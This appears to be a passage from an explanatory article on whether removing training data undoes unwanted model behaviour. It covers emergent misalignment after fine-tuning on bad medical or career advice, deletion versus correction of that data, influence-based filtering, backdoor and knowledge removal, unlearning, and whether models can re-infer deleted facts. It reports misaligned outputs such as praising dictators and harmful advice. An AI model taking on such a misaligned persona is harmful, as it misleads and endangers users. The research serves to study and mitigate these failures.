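The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of answers to eight selected questions but in only 6% over a wider set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) adds that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or the threshold changes. Comparisons of these rates are therefore safest within one experiment.

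One explanation is that the model treats the bad samples as evidence about what kind of author it should imitate. Nadaf looked for signs of this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful, and Nadaf recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

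If this is right, the bad samples make the model use an ability it had already learned from ordinary text, so deleting them would prevent the harmful behaviour but leave the ability in place. The evidence has gaps, though. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and in Nadaf's own runs the teaching version of the flawed code led to at least as many misaligned answers as the original. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested.

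Judging by the controls with harmless data, retraining without any of the bad samples would remove emergent misalignment, but leaving out only some of them has surprisingly little effect. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chat samples. Epifano then either deleted part of the bad advice or replaced it with correct answers to the same questions, keeping the number of training steps constant. The third and fourth columns are calculated from these numbers, with the chat samples counted as non-medical.

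| Change to the bad advice | Bad samples left | Bad share of all samples | Bad share of medical samples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,849 | 50% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 5,137 | 43% | 100% | 26.8% |
| Correct a quarter | 5,137 | 38% | 75% | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 3,424 | 33% | 100% | 26.3% |
| Correct half | 3,424 | 25% | 50% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice left it a smaller share of all samples than correcting a quarter did, yet the model gave more misaligned answers after the deletion. The rate of misaligned answers follows the bad share of the medical samples much more closely. This fits the dilution calculation for the white patch and the swapped cats, because a correction, unlike a deletion, contradicts the remaining bad advice. Adding correct answers to other medical questions after deleting a quarter of the bad ones also helped, but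 less (23.1%). These are averages of only three training runs, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

A small number of bad samples is also enough to cause the effect, as with triggers. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), training on a random 5% of 5,900 pieces of bad advice, about 295 samples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, though training on 1% produced little. An engineer who removed 90% of the bad advice might therefore see little improvement after retraining.

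The effect of deletion also depends on which samples are removed. Paulo and colleagues measured a misalignment rate of about 45% after training a model on bad career advice. Deleting a random fifth of the data did not change the rate. Deleting the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. In a dataset that was half good advice, a safety classifier separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, while influence scores did so less well. Filtering by influence still worked at least as well as filtering with the classifier, presumably because influence scores also distinguish between more and less harmful pieces of bad advice.

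*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each training sample strengthens a concept, such as "evil", instead of a particular answer. It represents the concept as a direction in the model's internal activity. Deleting the highest-scoring samples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every test, and a simplified version was about 20 times faster than ordinary influence functions. However, half of each dataset consisted of deliberately bad samples, and the search is harder in more ordinary data. Epifano cites work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on seven unwanted behaviours of an OLMo 3 model. For six of them, deleting the 10% or 25% of documents with the highest scores worked no better than deleting random documents.

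Bad medical advice is easy to recognise once somebody looks for it. But an engineer whose model has started praising dictators would probably search the training data for political text and have little reason to suspect a set of coding exercises.

Epifano's results also suggest a repair that doesn't require the engineer to identify every bad sample. After the model became misaligned, a short round of training on correct medical answers lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 points more than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. Correct answers to different medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original questions, so the engineer may only need to know the subject of the bad advice.

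### What has worked, and on what kind of text

Pawelczyk and colleagues had a complete list of the poisoned samples when they tried and failed to remove a backdoor from GPT-2. Without such a list, an alternative is to filter the data by subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models lacked that knowledge but kept their other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use the information when the prompt contained it.

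Filtering suits subjects with a recognisable vocabulary, but it would not catch a preference conveyed through lists of numbers. Someone also has to choose the subject before training starts. Still, the result suggests that the biology left in the training data was not enough for a model of this size to reconstruct what the filter had removed.

Most attempts to remove text after training target particular passages. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a model may still paraphrase a text it no longer reproduces. This does not necessarily mean that sample-level removal failed, because a model retrained without a deleted article could still describe the same events if other documents report them. But if the aim is to remove the content, a test that only compares the model's output with the original wording would wrongly pass a model that can still paraphrase it.

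The effect of removing text from a language model depends greatly on how typical the text is of the training data. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove both typical and atypical text. Atypical text took more steps to remove, but removing it hardly affected the quality of the model's other output. Removing typical text quickly lowered that quality, although a model trained without the text performed no worse. The damage therefore came from the removal method rather than the loss of the samples.

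Baluta and colleagues also found that the model forgot similar texts in the training data along with the targets, while similar texts outside it were almost unaffected. This is discouraging for someone trying to remove a pattern, since gradient ascent seems to have weakened a cluster of stored texts without much changing how the model treated new ones of the same kind.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared where models store memorised stories and memorised random strings. They trained small models on 20,000 simple stories, plus 100 further stories repeated 128 times each so that the models memorised them. In a second set-up, they added a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then tried two standard methods of finding and switching off the neurons responsible for the memorised text. The random strings were easier to remove. Removing the natural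 stories did more damage to general ability, which suggests that the models stored them partly in components also needed for ordinary language. They also prove that, in a simplified network, gradient descent does not arrive at a solution that keeps memorisation separate from general ability.

Their remedy works much like example-tied dropout for images. It assigns each repeated text a set of extra neurons, which the engineer switches off after training. Training on other texts doesn't disturb these neurons, so they gradually take over the memorised details. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, this closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, and the models did as well on new text as those trained in the usual way. An earlier attempt let repeated texts change only the extra neurons, which made the models worse because the shared neurons learned nothing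 from those texts.

However, just under half of the gap could remain. The method also needs a label for every repeated text in advance, though it tolerated errors in up to 10% of the labels. A pattern that runs through thousands of texts, such as a habit of bad advice, would still stay in the shared neurons, as it would with example-tied dropout.

### Whether a model can rebuild what is gone

Some researchers doubt that removing knowledge from a capable model can work, because the model may infer it again from what remains. Suppose that facts A and B together imply C, and an engineer wants to remove only C. The engineer could remove A or B as well, but then the model would lose a fact it was supposed to keep. The engineer could instead weaken the model's general ability to draw conclusions, but that would ruin it for most purposes. A third option is to try to train an exception, so that the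 model reasons normally except from A and B to C. Such an exception is likely to be shallow, and a differently worded question or a little further training may lead the model to infer C again.

The experiment with City 50337 supports the first part of this argument, since the model drew conclusions from scattered training data without any written reasoning. A model that can reason at length before it answers, or search the web, has more ways to infer C from A and B. The argument is strongest for abilities that have both good and bad uses. Writing secure code requires an understanding of how attacks work, so there may be no set of samples whose removal would take away a model's ability to attack software without also taking away its ability to write secure code.

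The usual reply is that rare facts and particular texts can still be removed. A private telephone number does not follow from anything else in the training data, so a model that has lost it cannot infer it again. The experiments by Baluta and colleagues and by Ghosal and colleagues fit this reply, because untypical texts and random strings were the ones they could remove with little damage. The same holds for most of what people ask companies to delete, such as addresses, account numbers and the exact wording of a document.

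Rarity alone isn't a reliable guide, though. The name "City 50337" appeared only in one small dataset, but a model could still identify the city because each document tied the name to places the model had already learned about. Deleting the documents that state a fact outright is not enough to remove it if the remaining data imply it. The remaining data usually don't imply an arbitrary number, but they often do imply the location of a city, the gist of a widely reported event or a person's medical condition.
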